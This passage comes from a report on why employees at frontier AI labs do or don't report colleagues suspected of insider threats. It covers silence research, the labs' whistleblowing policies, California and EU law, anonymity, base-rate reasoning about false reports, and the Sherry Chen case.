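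Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), in *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, asked about these drawbacks in interviews at 16 financial services organizations. The study, from Carleton University in Canada, first appeared in 2024. It describes confusion about how reporting worked. Some people gave both positive and negative answers about whether they would report a coworker. Employees wanted to report behavior that suggested an insider threat, "but not at their own expense".

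People who say they would report a colleague and then contradict themselves may be sincere. Saying yes is much easier when they think of a thief in general than when they picture the person at the next desk. Interviews can't show how many would actually report. But there is confusion at banks despite their long experience with regulators, fraud and mandatory training, so the much younger AI labs likely have at least as much.

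One reason people stay silent is that reporting a colleague can make other people dislike them. In both of Treviño and Victor's scenario studies, participants saw peer reporters as highly ethical but also unlikable. An employer can forbid managers to punish an employee for reporting, but it can't order colleagues to socialize with that employee.

Reporting a colleague can also feel disloyal. Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young argued in 2013 that people deciding whether to report weigh fairness against loyalty, since fairness requires treating a wrongdoer like anyone else and loyalty requires protecting one's own. They found that people who had just written a short essay on the value of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than those who had written about loyalty. This held in a study where participants could report another online worker for poor work. But reporting a stranger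 online requires little sacrifice, and the essay's effect may not last. The engineer also has loyalties to other teammates, the lab and the public, who may all suffer if the teammate is hiding something.

People also follow rules about speaking up that nobody taught them. James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five of these in 2011, using interviews at a large technology company followed by surveys. People assumed that a boss would take criticism of a project personally, that they needed solid data or a solution before speaking, that they should never go over the boss's head, that they should never embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up would damage their careers. These beliefs helped explain who kept quiet, beyond the causes researchers already knew about.

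Detert and Edmondson studied speaking up to bosses about work rather than reporting a colleague, but at least two of the beliefs easily apply to both. An engineer who thinks they need solid data will either wait for proof or look for it, and guidance for clearance holders advises against investigating privately. An engineer who thinks it's wrong to bypass the manager won't go to the security team, even if the manager is the teammate's closest friend.

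Finally, people reasonably worry about harming someone innocent. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of doctors about a formal hospital review process, includes comments such as "Fired… career ended" and "Sham review ruined me". These are unverified accounts from one side of a dispute, but an employee deciding whether to report has no better information and will probably remember the worst story they have heard.

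### Expecting something to be done

In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the idea of organizational silence, in which employees across an organization hold back what they know about its problems. They attributed it to a "climate of silence", a shared belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. They traced that belief to managers who fear criticism and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. Such managers make decisions at the top and rarely ask employees for their views. Employees compare their experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless, and the managers then mistake their silence for agreement.

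This was a theoretical argument. In a 2003 follow-up with Patricia Hewlin, Morrison and Milliken interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They worried more about getting a bad reputation or damaging a relationship than about formal punishment, and many thought speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample is much too small to give a general rate, but the reasons are similar to those the doctors gave.

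Employees who expect nothing to happen if they report a colleague are sometimes right. Fortune's *What will it take for finance workers to report wrongdoing* (2012) describes a study of 500,000 employees at 150 companies by the Corporate Executive Board, a consulting firm. Employees failed to report half of the misconduct they saw, often because they feared retaliation. In addition, 60% of managers said they would tell a senior executive about a case only if its impact exceeded a million dollars. A manager with that attitude would probably not tell an executive about the missing logs, which have so far cost the lab nothing.

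The immediate boss matters a great deal because employees prefer to report concerns to them. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) cite a KPMG survey from 2000 in which most employees liked the idea of reporting unethical conduct to their supervisor, but many didn't feel encouraged to. Their own research, summarized in the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, found that supervisors and coworkers play a critical part in the decision to report. Mayer contrasts this with the usual view that reporting depends on personal character. If Mayer is right, a lab can't solve the problem of silence just by hiring brave people.

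Some evidence also suggests that people consider what will happen to the person they report. Victor, Trevino and Shapiro (1993), in *Peer reporting of unethical behavior*, surveyed fast food restaurant staff about theft by coworkers. People were more inclined to report a thief if they saw reporting as part of their role, if the theft hurt the group, and if they thought the company's procedures were fair. Whether they had actually reported a theft was also linked to whether they thought the company punished thieves appropriately.

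### Stated intentions and real reports

The restaurant study separated what people said they would do from what they had done. Most research measures only intentions, because it is far easier to ask people about a hypothetical thief than to find people who have known a colleague who stole. A 2005 review of whistleblowing research by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined results from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to people's intentions to report than to whether they had reported.

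An effort to increase reporting may lead people to say they would report a colleague but hardly change what they do. DesRoches said in Medscape's *Would You Report an Impaired Physician* that a hypothetical question will often get "an idealized answer".

Research on real cases deserves more weight than research on hypothetical ones, despite problems such as faulty memory and a small number of cases. A lab that surveys its staff could ask whether they had seen anything in the past year that they thought someone should report, and what they did about it. It would learn little by asking "Would you report a colleague?"

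### A simple model of the decision

The following inequality puts most of these considerations together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities in a lab. A person speaks up if

**p × a × B > C + (1 − p) × H**

- **p** is how likely the person thinks it is that the colleague is doing harm.
- **a** is the chance that the organization will act properly on a report.
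- **B** is the harm that proper action would avert.
- **C** is the cost to the person who reports.
- **H** is the harm to the colleague if the colleague is innocent.

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the teammate is hiding something and a 50% chance that the lab would handle a report properly. On an arbitrary scale, B is 100, C is 3 and H is 4. The left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 and the right side is 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, so the engineer stays silent because the right side is larger.

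Now suppose the lab has a better record, and the engineer puts the chance of proper action at 80%. The left side rises to 8, so the engineer speaks, even though the evidence against the teammate and the engineer's courage haven't changed.

With the chance of proper action still at 50%, the engineer would also speak if the personal burden of reporting (C) fell below 1.4, or if one more clue raised the suspicion from 10% to 13%. With the original numbers, the right side without C is 3.6, which is less than 5, so the report would be worth making for everyone except the engineer.

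The bystander effect can also keep the engineer silent. In the case where the engineer speaks, adding a 40% chance that somebody else will report the logs anyway means the engineer's report makes a difference only 60% of the time. That reduces both the expected benefit and the expected harm to an innocent teammate by 40%, but the engineer still faces the full personal downside. The expected benefit is now 4.8 and the total expected downside is 5.16, so the engineer goes back to saying nothing.

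People don't actually do this arithmetic, and a loyal friend may refuse to weigh the matter at all. The quantities also affect one another. A lab that investigates carefully will both raise a and lower H. A lab that fires people on suspicion may look decisive, but it makes a mistaken report much more harmful.

In the model, a and C look equally open to change, and the evidence doesn't clearly show which matters more. More doctors had kept quiet because they thought nothing would happen than because they feared retribution, but the difference was small (46 versus 36).

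### What is particular to frontier labs

No published study has asked lab staff why they kept quiet about a colleague. But several features of these workplaces probably affect the numbers in the model.

Small teams have opposite effects on two of the steps. The bystander experiments suggest that an engineer with only one or two teammates should feel more responsible, but the doctors' survey suggests that this may not be enough to make them report. Among doctors who knew of an unfit colleague, 76% of those in hospitals had reported the person, compared with 44% of those in practices with one or two doctors. The second figure comes from only 63 doctors, but the gap is large. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedures, or may fear losing the referrals they depend on. In a team of four, the teammate could also guess who had reported the missing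 logs, even if the lab promised confidentiality.

Reporting a colleague who is also a friend can have consequences outside work. Many AI researchers know each other from graduate school or belong to the same social circles, and some share homes. A person who reports a housemate risks losing both a friend and a place to live. Housemates are also among the most likely to notice a change, because they see more of each other's lives, but they may be the least willing to mention it.

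Equity, the shares that staff receive as part of their pay, can encourage or discourage reporting. If a colleague steals model weights, the theft threatens the value of everyone's shares, and Treviño and Victor's theory predicts that the team will approve of a report. If a colleague falsifies a safety test so that a launch can go ahead, the shares may rise in value, and a report would cost the whole team money, at least in the short run. Staff may also fear losing shares they haven't yet earned if they have to leave.

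Reporting a colleague is a much greater personal risk for some employees because of their visas. A foreign employee on an H-1B, a common US work visa, usually has up to 60 days after losing their job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. In the doctors' survey, which is only a loose parallel, 45% of doctors who had trained abroad reported an unfit colleague, compared with 73% of those who had trained in the United States. The survey didn't ask about visas, and many of the foreign-trained doctors may have been citizens. DesRoches and colleagues think that doctors outside the majority may feel more exposed to retaliation. In a lab worried about foreign spies, an employee from abroad might also fear that reporting someone else would draw attention to themselves.

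Labs also depend heavily on a few brilliant people, and colleagues may treat them differently. In a survey by Red Goat, a cybersecurity company, respondents imagined a person who worked strange hours and brought unauthorized people into the company. Almost all said they would report a new employee (96%) or a contractor (97%), but only 14% would report a senior employee, according to OODA Loop's *Senior Staff Immune from Insider Threat Finger Pointing* (2019). The real figure for senior staff could be even lower if people tend to give idealized answers to such questions. A doctor in the survey about hospital reviews similarly complained that those who bring in the most billable work are "never reported".

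Some of this deference is reasonable, because a senior person is more likely to have permission for something unusual. But it also affects the earlier steps, before anyone thinks about retaliation. If the teammate had designed half of the training system, the engineer might assume there was a clever reason for switching off the logs. The engineer would probably have gone straight to the security team if someone in their second week had made the same change.

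## Reporting channels at frontier labs and the laws behind them

Someone who decides to report a colleague must choose whom to tell, and that choice affects who learns their name, who investigates and which laws protect them. Suppose a researcher is on a five-person team that tests a new model for dangerous abilities. A teammate writes in a summary that the model refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons, but the researcher remembers seeing 80% in the raw results. The teammate may have fixed a grading error and rerun the test, or may have changed the number so the launch could go ahead.

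### OpenAI's separate tracks for misconduct and safety concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, and OpenAI's examples include intentional violations of its policies on testing AI safely. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm people, for instance because of a gap in pre-launch checks.

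The researcher's suspicion fits both descriptions. The teammate may have broken the rules on testing, and the company may be about to release a model that is more dangerous than its leaders believe. But OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently.

OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal or compliance team, the company's security investigators, or an anonymous service called the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to an investigation team, which gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The person who raised the concern gets an update within 30 days of reporting it, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

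OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings, though they can also take them to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. This review is meant to ensure that the right people make the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation. The policy sets no deadline for the review, and OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when it ends.

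The researcher would therefore do better to report misconduct and mention the launch date. Safety reviewers might conclude that the right executives had approved the launch and never check the number those executives relied on.

OpenAI shares the name of the person reporting with a limited number of people who need to know it. On a small team, the manager who agrees on the outcome may well supervise both the researcher and the teammate, and the policy doesn't promise to keep the name from that manager. Staff in the EU have a stronger promise, because OpenAI needs their explicit consent to identify them to anyone beyond authorized personnel, unless the law requires disclosure.

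OpenAI's policy covers misconduct ranging from bribery to bullying, and staff who aren't sure whether something counts should "tell us anyway". This scope is much broader than the short list of reportable acts that PERSEREC recommended for clearance holders, and it may leave staff unsure what matters most. But OpenAI does require managers to pass concerns on promptly, which addresses a failure evident in the Defense Department's missing incident reports.

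### Anthropic's route for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the officer. Jared Kaplan was the officer at the time.

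Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, gives staff more choice than the older policy. They can take a concern to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the concern is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic's president has also sat on its board, so the same person could meet the requirements of both documents. But a researcher who read only the older policy might think the officer was the only person to approach about a teammate, which would be a problem if the officer had already approved the test.

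Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take corrective action if it confirms the report, and document what it finds. The company updates its board quarterly on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate, and promptly tells the board about any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. The framework sets no deadline for replying to the person who reported. OpenAI's misconduct track is thus better for a researcher who wants to know when they will hear back, while Anthropic's commitments make the board more likely to hear about the case.

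A falsified test probably counts as a breach, because Anthropic uses test results in the risk reports that its framework requires. Selling ordinary company documents probably doesn't. According to AIWI, Anthropic says other internal policies cover other misconduct, but it had not published them. Outsiders therefore can't tell who would receive a report about a teammate selling documents, or how long the reporting employee would wait for an answer.

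### What the other labs have published

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for whistleblowing policies at eight companies in November 2025 and found no full public policy at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), all three had still not published one in January 2026.

Google said in its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its whistleblowing policy was public, and pointed to its code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. It added that several internal policies also apply. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, viewed Google more favorably than the institute's researchers did, and praised its openness about the policy in an interview with Fortune (2025).

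Google also described the most complete timetable of any lab. It said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reports the outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the person who made the report may take the matter to company leaders or a regulator. A Google DeepMind researcher who can read the internal policies may be able to rely on this timetable, but outsiders can't check it.

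Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that the institute could not find, although the company's reporting line is public. xAI told the institute that its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations and set no timetable. An xAI researcher who suspected a teammate of breaking an internal testing rule might therefore have no formal way to report it. The institute does not grade Microsoft. Microsoft's framework for frontier models lets employees raise concerns through the company's general reporting channels, anonymously if they wish.

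### What California law protects

Two California laws matter most because many of these companies' staff work in the state. The older one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, it protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation and report it to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A teammate usually has no such authority, so confiding in one may not be protected.

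The newer law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects "covered employees" who report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few model behaviors, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

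Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that it is unclear how broadly courts will read this definition. It could cover only a few members of the safety team, or almost anyone with security duties. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities very likely qualifies, but the engineer with the missing logs may not.

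Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting these dangers or violations of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. OpenAI's policy fits these requirements poorly because many catastrophic-risk reports would presumably go through its safety track, which has no timetable.

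If a company fires a covered employee who reported, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This is a strong protection in court. The state's penalty is weak, with a maximum fine of $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI, but an employee can also sue for damages.

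Under SB 53, an employee can use the internal channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation is real. An employee who reports only a hunch may have no remedy under the law if a manager works out who made the report and retaliates.

Neither law covers contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OpenAI's policy protects contractors from retaliation, but a company policy gives weaker protection than a law.

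### When the suspect is a colleague rather than the company

SB 53 was written mainly to address dangers from what a company does, so a report about one colleague fits it awkwardly, as in the case of the falsified test. The law forbids a developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If only the teammate knows that the 98% figure is wrong, the company may publish it honestly without breaking the law.

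A court could decide instead that the teammate's knowledge counts as the company's, or that the company failed to follow its own published safety framework, which SB 53 also requires it to follow. The law is too new for anyone to be sure. The researcher's report would also change the company's position, because a manager who learned of the mismatch and published the number anyway could hardly claim good faith. A later report about that manager might then have better legal protection than the original report about the teammate.

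Section 1102.5 fills part of the gap. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to California employment law, notes that the section also protects reports that involve only a coworker. But the coworker must still seem to have broken a law, and much of the behavior a lab would want reported breaks only company rules.

The table gives one reading of how the two laws would apply to an employee in California. It is not legal advice, and courts may disagree.

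| What a colleague seems to have done | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's protection for reporting dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Probably applies, because stealing trade secrets is a crime | Doubtful, unless the theft shows that the lab stores a dangerous model carelessly |
| Secretly recorded a private meeting | Probably applies, because this is usually a crime in California | Does not apply |
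| Falsified a safety test | Unclear, and may depend on what the lab publishes | Possible for a covered employee, if the false result hides a catastrophic risk |
| Switched off logging against company rules | Probably doesn't apply, unless this breaches a framework the law requires the lab to follow | Unlikely |

Where neither law applies, the employee has only the company's promise not to retaliate. AIWI warns that employees usually cannot enforce such promises, because most US technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at will.

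The gap matters more for misconduct that helps the company, such as a falsified test, than for theft, which the lab wants to hear about. A lab could close most of the gap by promising in employment contracts not to punish anyone for reporting a colleague in good faith, even if the colleague broke no law.

### European rules and federal bills

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people than California's laws do. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive covers former employees, job applicants, contractors and people who help someone report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

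Since August 2026, the directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. That act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. These duties fall on the company, so, as in California, it may be unclear whether one teammate's act legally counts as the company's. But OpenAI's EU appendix protects good-faith reports of potential breaches even when it is uncertain how the law applies, so a researcher in Paris could report the mismatch without first settling that question.

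National laws can go further. The policy's Irish appendix lists reportable wrongs, including criminal offences, which would cover theft by a colleague. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a separate law protects workers who disclose crimes or dangers to health and safety.

The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure. In a post introducing its policy, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

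The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect AI staff throughout the United States, but it had not become law by January 2026. AIWI's *Publications* page lists an analysis from July that was still proposing amendments. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the bill would cover reports of security failures that could let others acquire emerging AI technology. That wording would suit a report about weak controls on model weights, and perhaps one about a colleague exploiting those controls. Cleary Gottlieb also describes bills that would create an incentive program for people who report export violations, which could matter if a colleague were sending controlled technology abroad.

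Following a company's advice to report internally can leave people without a federal protection against retaliation. The Dodd-Frank Act bars retaliation against people who report securities violations, but the Supreme Court has ruled that this protection does not cover those who tell only their employer and not the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Anonymity on a team of five

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they accept anonymous reports. Anonymity reduces the personal risk of speaking up.

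However, the facts in an anonymous report can still identify the person who made it. Only someone who had seen the raw results could know that 98% was wrong. If only the researcher and one other person had seen them, the teammate would have a 50% chance of guessing who reported it. A correct guess would be more likely if the researcher had asked the teammate about the number the week before.

OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone, which protects against technical tracing but not against a guess based on the facts in the report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies can probably work out who made many internal reports, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy opens its channel to all staff, which is sensible but helps little when the facts leave only two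 possible reporters.

Letting more people see test results would help more. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. If many of them could also see the raw scores, many could have spotted the mismatch, and the teammate would find it much harder to guess who had. But wider access would also let a thief steal more.

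Anonymous reports are also harder to follow up. The Integrity Line lets investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, but only if the reporter keeps checking for them. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. A reporter who removes every identifying detail may therefore leave too little to investigate.

How much this matters depends on the evidence. The researcher could write, "Compare the summary with the stored results of the March 3 run," and an investigator could check the claim without hearing from them again. The engineer's evidence about the missing logs is mostly a false excuse that the teammate made in conversation. To report anonymously, the engineer would have to leave out the excuse, which is the most suspicious part, or include it and reveal who had heard it.

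On small teams, a confidential report is often better than an anonymous one, at least for people who trust the investigator. The researcher gives the investigator their name, and the investigator keeps it from the team. They can discuss in advance which details would expose the researcher. The investigator could also check test results from several teams at once, so that it looks like a routine audit to the teammate. This takes extra staff time, but much less if the lab already runs such audits regularly.

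Better logs could make investigations less dependent on the reporter's testimony. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including concerning behavior by insiders. Such logs might prove what the model scored, but a company could also search them for who opened the raw results the day before the report arrived, as it might when looking for a leaker. A lab that wants people to use its reporting channel should forbid managers and investigators to search for reporters this way.

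### What outside reviewers found and how the labs answered

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scored the policies on more than two dozen provisions, apparently out of ten. The table shows the average for each group of provisions.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
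| Channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| How the company investigates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The leading labs did well at inviting reports and promising protection, but very badly at committing to what happens after a report is made. None scored above zero for having an appeal process, measuring results or watching for retaliation after a case closed. This weakness could discourage reports from people who already doubt that reporting will achieve anything.

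The scores measure documents rather than behavior. Google scored zero on acknowledging reports within seven days, even though it had told the institute that it does so, perhaps because the reviewers saw no document confirming it. Some scores are also out of date. Since the scoring, OpenAI has added its two-day acknowledgment. It also says it may contact people 30 to 45 days after certain cases close, including retaliation and harassment cases, to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. In its December policy, Anthropic commits to monitoring compliance through internal and external reviews.

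The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) called the quality scores for Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

AIWI, which had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy, gave the new version a fairly good review. It found that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. AIWI praised the compliance team's central role, which reduces the influence of company lawyers whose duty is to protect the company. But it found no appeal process, no clear independence from executives and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The policy also doesn't explicitly commit to SB 53's monthly updates for people who report concerns or its quarterly reports to directors. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down.

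OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent its criticism, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI. Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it expected to share more soon, and published its partial policy weeks later. The Information reports that another, unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish their policies.

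Some critics doubt that staff should use internal channels at all. AIWI cites figures showing that about 75% of whistleblowers behind successful SEC cases had first reported internally, and that 95% of those in retaliation cases the SEC documented had done the same. If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. But the two figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be very different. They also concern wrongdoing that companies often had reason to hide, unlike a theft by one of their own staff.

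For the falsified test, the decision depends on whether the researcher thinks the company would want to know. If so, an internal report is the quickest way to stop the launch. If the researcher suspects that managers asked for the better number, AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first makes more sense, and a report to the state attorney general becomes a serious option. In either case, the researcher should not email the raw results home for safekeeping. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents outside its systems as theft unless the law protects it, so a reporter who does this could become the subject of the investigation. Noting the file's location and the date of the test would be safer.

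## How a report is assessed: false alarms, evidence and fairness to the accused

After the engineer reports the missing logs, or the researcher reports the altered test result, someone at the lab has to decide how seriously to take the report. Thieves and saboteurs are presumably rare, so most reports suggesting theft or sabotage will be mistaken.

### Why most first reports are wrong

Even if colleagues are good judges, most of the people they report may be innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 3,000 staff, three of whom are undermining safety, and that in a year colleagues report 30% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. A guilty person is then 30 times as likely to be reported as an innocent one. But 30% of three people is about one true report, and 1% of the other 2,997 is about 30 false ones, so only about 3% of the people reported are guilty.

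The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before any report, the odds that a given employee is guilty are 3 to 2,997, or 1 to 999. A report multiplies them by 30, which gives 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies them by 30 again, which gives 900 to 999, a probability of about 47%.

The second report has this effect only if it is independent. If the second colleague heard the story from the first, they might repeat it whether or not it was true, so their report adds almost no evidence and the figure stays near 3%. One person with a grudge could also send two anonymous reports.

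Two people can make the same mistake about a colleague without ever having discussed them. If two teammates separately notice the missing logs, one accidental settings error would explain both reports. The evidence would be much stronger if one report was about the logs and another, from a different team, was about a borrowed password. Whoever takes a report should therefore ask how the person knows and whom they have talked to.

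A 3% chance of guilt justifies a quiet check of the records, but not punishment. If the lab fired everyone colleagues reported, it would remove about one saboteur and 30 innocent people, and leave the other two saboteurs in place.

A figure of 3% is alarmingly high when the suspect can copy the lab's model weights, but the lab can suspend that person's access to the weights for a few days while it checks. The suspension gives the lab most of the protection that firing would, and an innocent person can recover from it.

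The table extends the example, assuming that a records check finds a real problem for 95% of guilty people and a misleading one for 5% of innocent people.

| Evidence | Chance of guilt | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 3% | Check the records quietly |
| Two reports repeating one rumor | About 3% | Check the records quietly |
| One report and a problem in the records | 36% | Limit the relevant access and ask for an explanation |
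| Two independent reports | 47% | Limit the relevant access and investigate formally |
| Two independent reports and a problem in the records | 94% | Hold a hearing, which may lead to dismissal |

### How many reports companies confirm

Companies confirm far more than 3% of reports. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received by 4,052 organizations in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems, including the one named in Anthropic's 2025 policy. At the median organization, investigators found 44% of reports at least partly correct. The median was 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous ones.

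These figures don't contradict the example, because they measure something different. Most workplace reports concern problems far more common than sabotage, such as rudeness or unfair treatment. Investigators also confirm acts rather than motives. They substantiated 73% of reports about confidential and proprietary information, but that would include an employee who emailed a file home to finish some work as well as one who stole it. NAVEX also leaves out reports that closed for lack of information, which makes the rates look higher.

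The data suggest that the example has too many false reports. The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, or about 50 a year across all subjects in a company of 3,000, so 31 about undermining safety alone seems like a lot. If colleagues wrongly reported only one innocent person in a thousand, there would be three false reports a year. A reported person would then have about a 23% chance of being guilty, so a report would still be a poor basis for firing anyone.

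The gap between named and anonymous reports may arise because investigators can ask a named person more questions. Only 31% of anonymous reports led to further contact from the reporter. People with stronger evidence may also be more willing to give their names. Investigators still confirmed about a third of anonymous reports, too many for a lab to ignore.

The median time to close an investigation also rose, from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. Four weeks is a long wait for someone who is innocent, and someone who is guilty could copy a lot of material in that time.

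### Screening everyone for risky personalities

*An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) concluded that it was premature to screen most or all Defense Department applicants psychologically, which an employer might hope to do instead of relying on reports. The department had asked PERSEREC whether to expand screening that far, and the researchers reviewed existing studies and interviewed nine experts.

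They did find that some traits, including narcissism, are related to insider attacks. But much of the evidence comes from studies of people who had already attacked, and some of the traits are common. Using traits such as introversion to predict attacks would produce "many false positives". In the invented lab, a test that flagged 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent would flag two or three saboteurs and about 300 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be guilty.

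Job applicants also distort their answers to look good, and Baweja and colleagues cite one estimate that between 24% and 50% do so deliberately. A clinician-rated procedure avoids relying on those answers, but it takes at least three hours per person, or at least 9,000 hours for 3,000 staff.

All nine experts still wanted the department to screen more people, though not everyone. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the highest-risk jobs and also testing employees when there is a specific reason, such as a coworker's report. Preventing even one attack could be worth a great deal, so there is a reasonable case for testing the few people who can copy a lab's best model.

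Testing someone because a coworker reported them risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a colleague reports an engineer partly because he is cold and keeps to himself, and the engineer then scores as introverted and disagreeable on a personality test. The test has only measured the traits that bothered the colleague, so the result isn't a second piece of evidence.

### A mistaken report and six years of consequences

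Sherry Chen's case shows how much harm can follow when an organization mishandles a report. Chen, a Chinese-born US citizen, forecast river levels for the National Weather Service in Ohio. The account of her case comes from *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce* (2018), written by a judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against discipline.

On a family visit to Beijing in 2012, Chen met a former classmate who had become a vice minister for water resources. He asked how the United States paid for dam repairs and how much water it stored. Back home, Chen looked for answers, asked colleagues and sent him public information. She also phoned an official at the Army Corps of Engineers and mentioned that Chinese colleagues had asked for the information. The official told her own security officer that a "foreign interest" might be collecting dam manuals.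 The official described Chen as "a US citizen, but a Chinese national", and later testified that she had meant a naturalized citizen.

The official had accurately reported a request that could have been part of something serious. But all the information Chen sent to China was public. She had also opened a restricted dam database with a password from a coworker, who kept it in an office binder for colleagues to use in emergencies. He had shown her around the database and could explain why she needed it for her work.

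Agents from the Commerce Department, which includes the weather service, questioned Chen for about seven hours in June 2013. They also interviewed the coworker, but decided that what he said about the password and her work was not material and left it out of the file. The judge called this "both puzzling and unfortunate". Federal agents arrested Chen at her office in October 2014, on charges of unauthorized access to the database and lying to investigators. Prosecutors dropped the charges five months later.

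The department then fired her in March 2016. Two years later, the judge rejected three of its four charges. The remaining charge did not concern China or the original report. Chen had agreed not to tell anyone that she was sending non-proprietary data to a former colleague for an academic paper. The judge reduced the penalty to a 15-day suspension.

Nearly six years had passed since the phone call. The accusation itself had damaged the trust of Chen's supervisor. He had considered her a model employee, but he testified that the "shocking charges in the indictment" changed his view of her.

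### How a lab could handle a report

Someone with no stake in the outcome should take the report, which rules out anyone who manages either employee or needs the training run finished. In the missing-logs case, the person taking the report would record what the engineer saw and heard separately from what the engineer suspects, because an investigator can check "Logging stopped at 2:10 and he blamed a full disk" but not "He seems disloyal."

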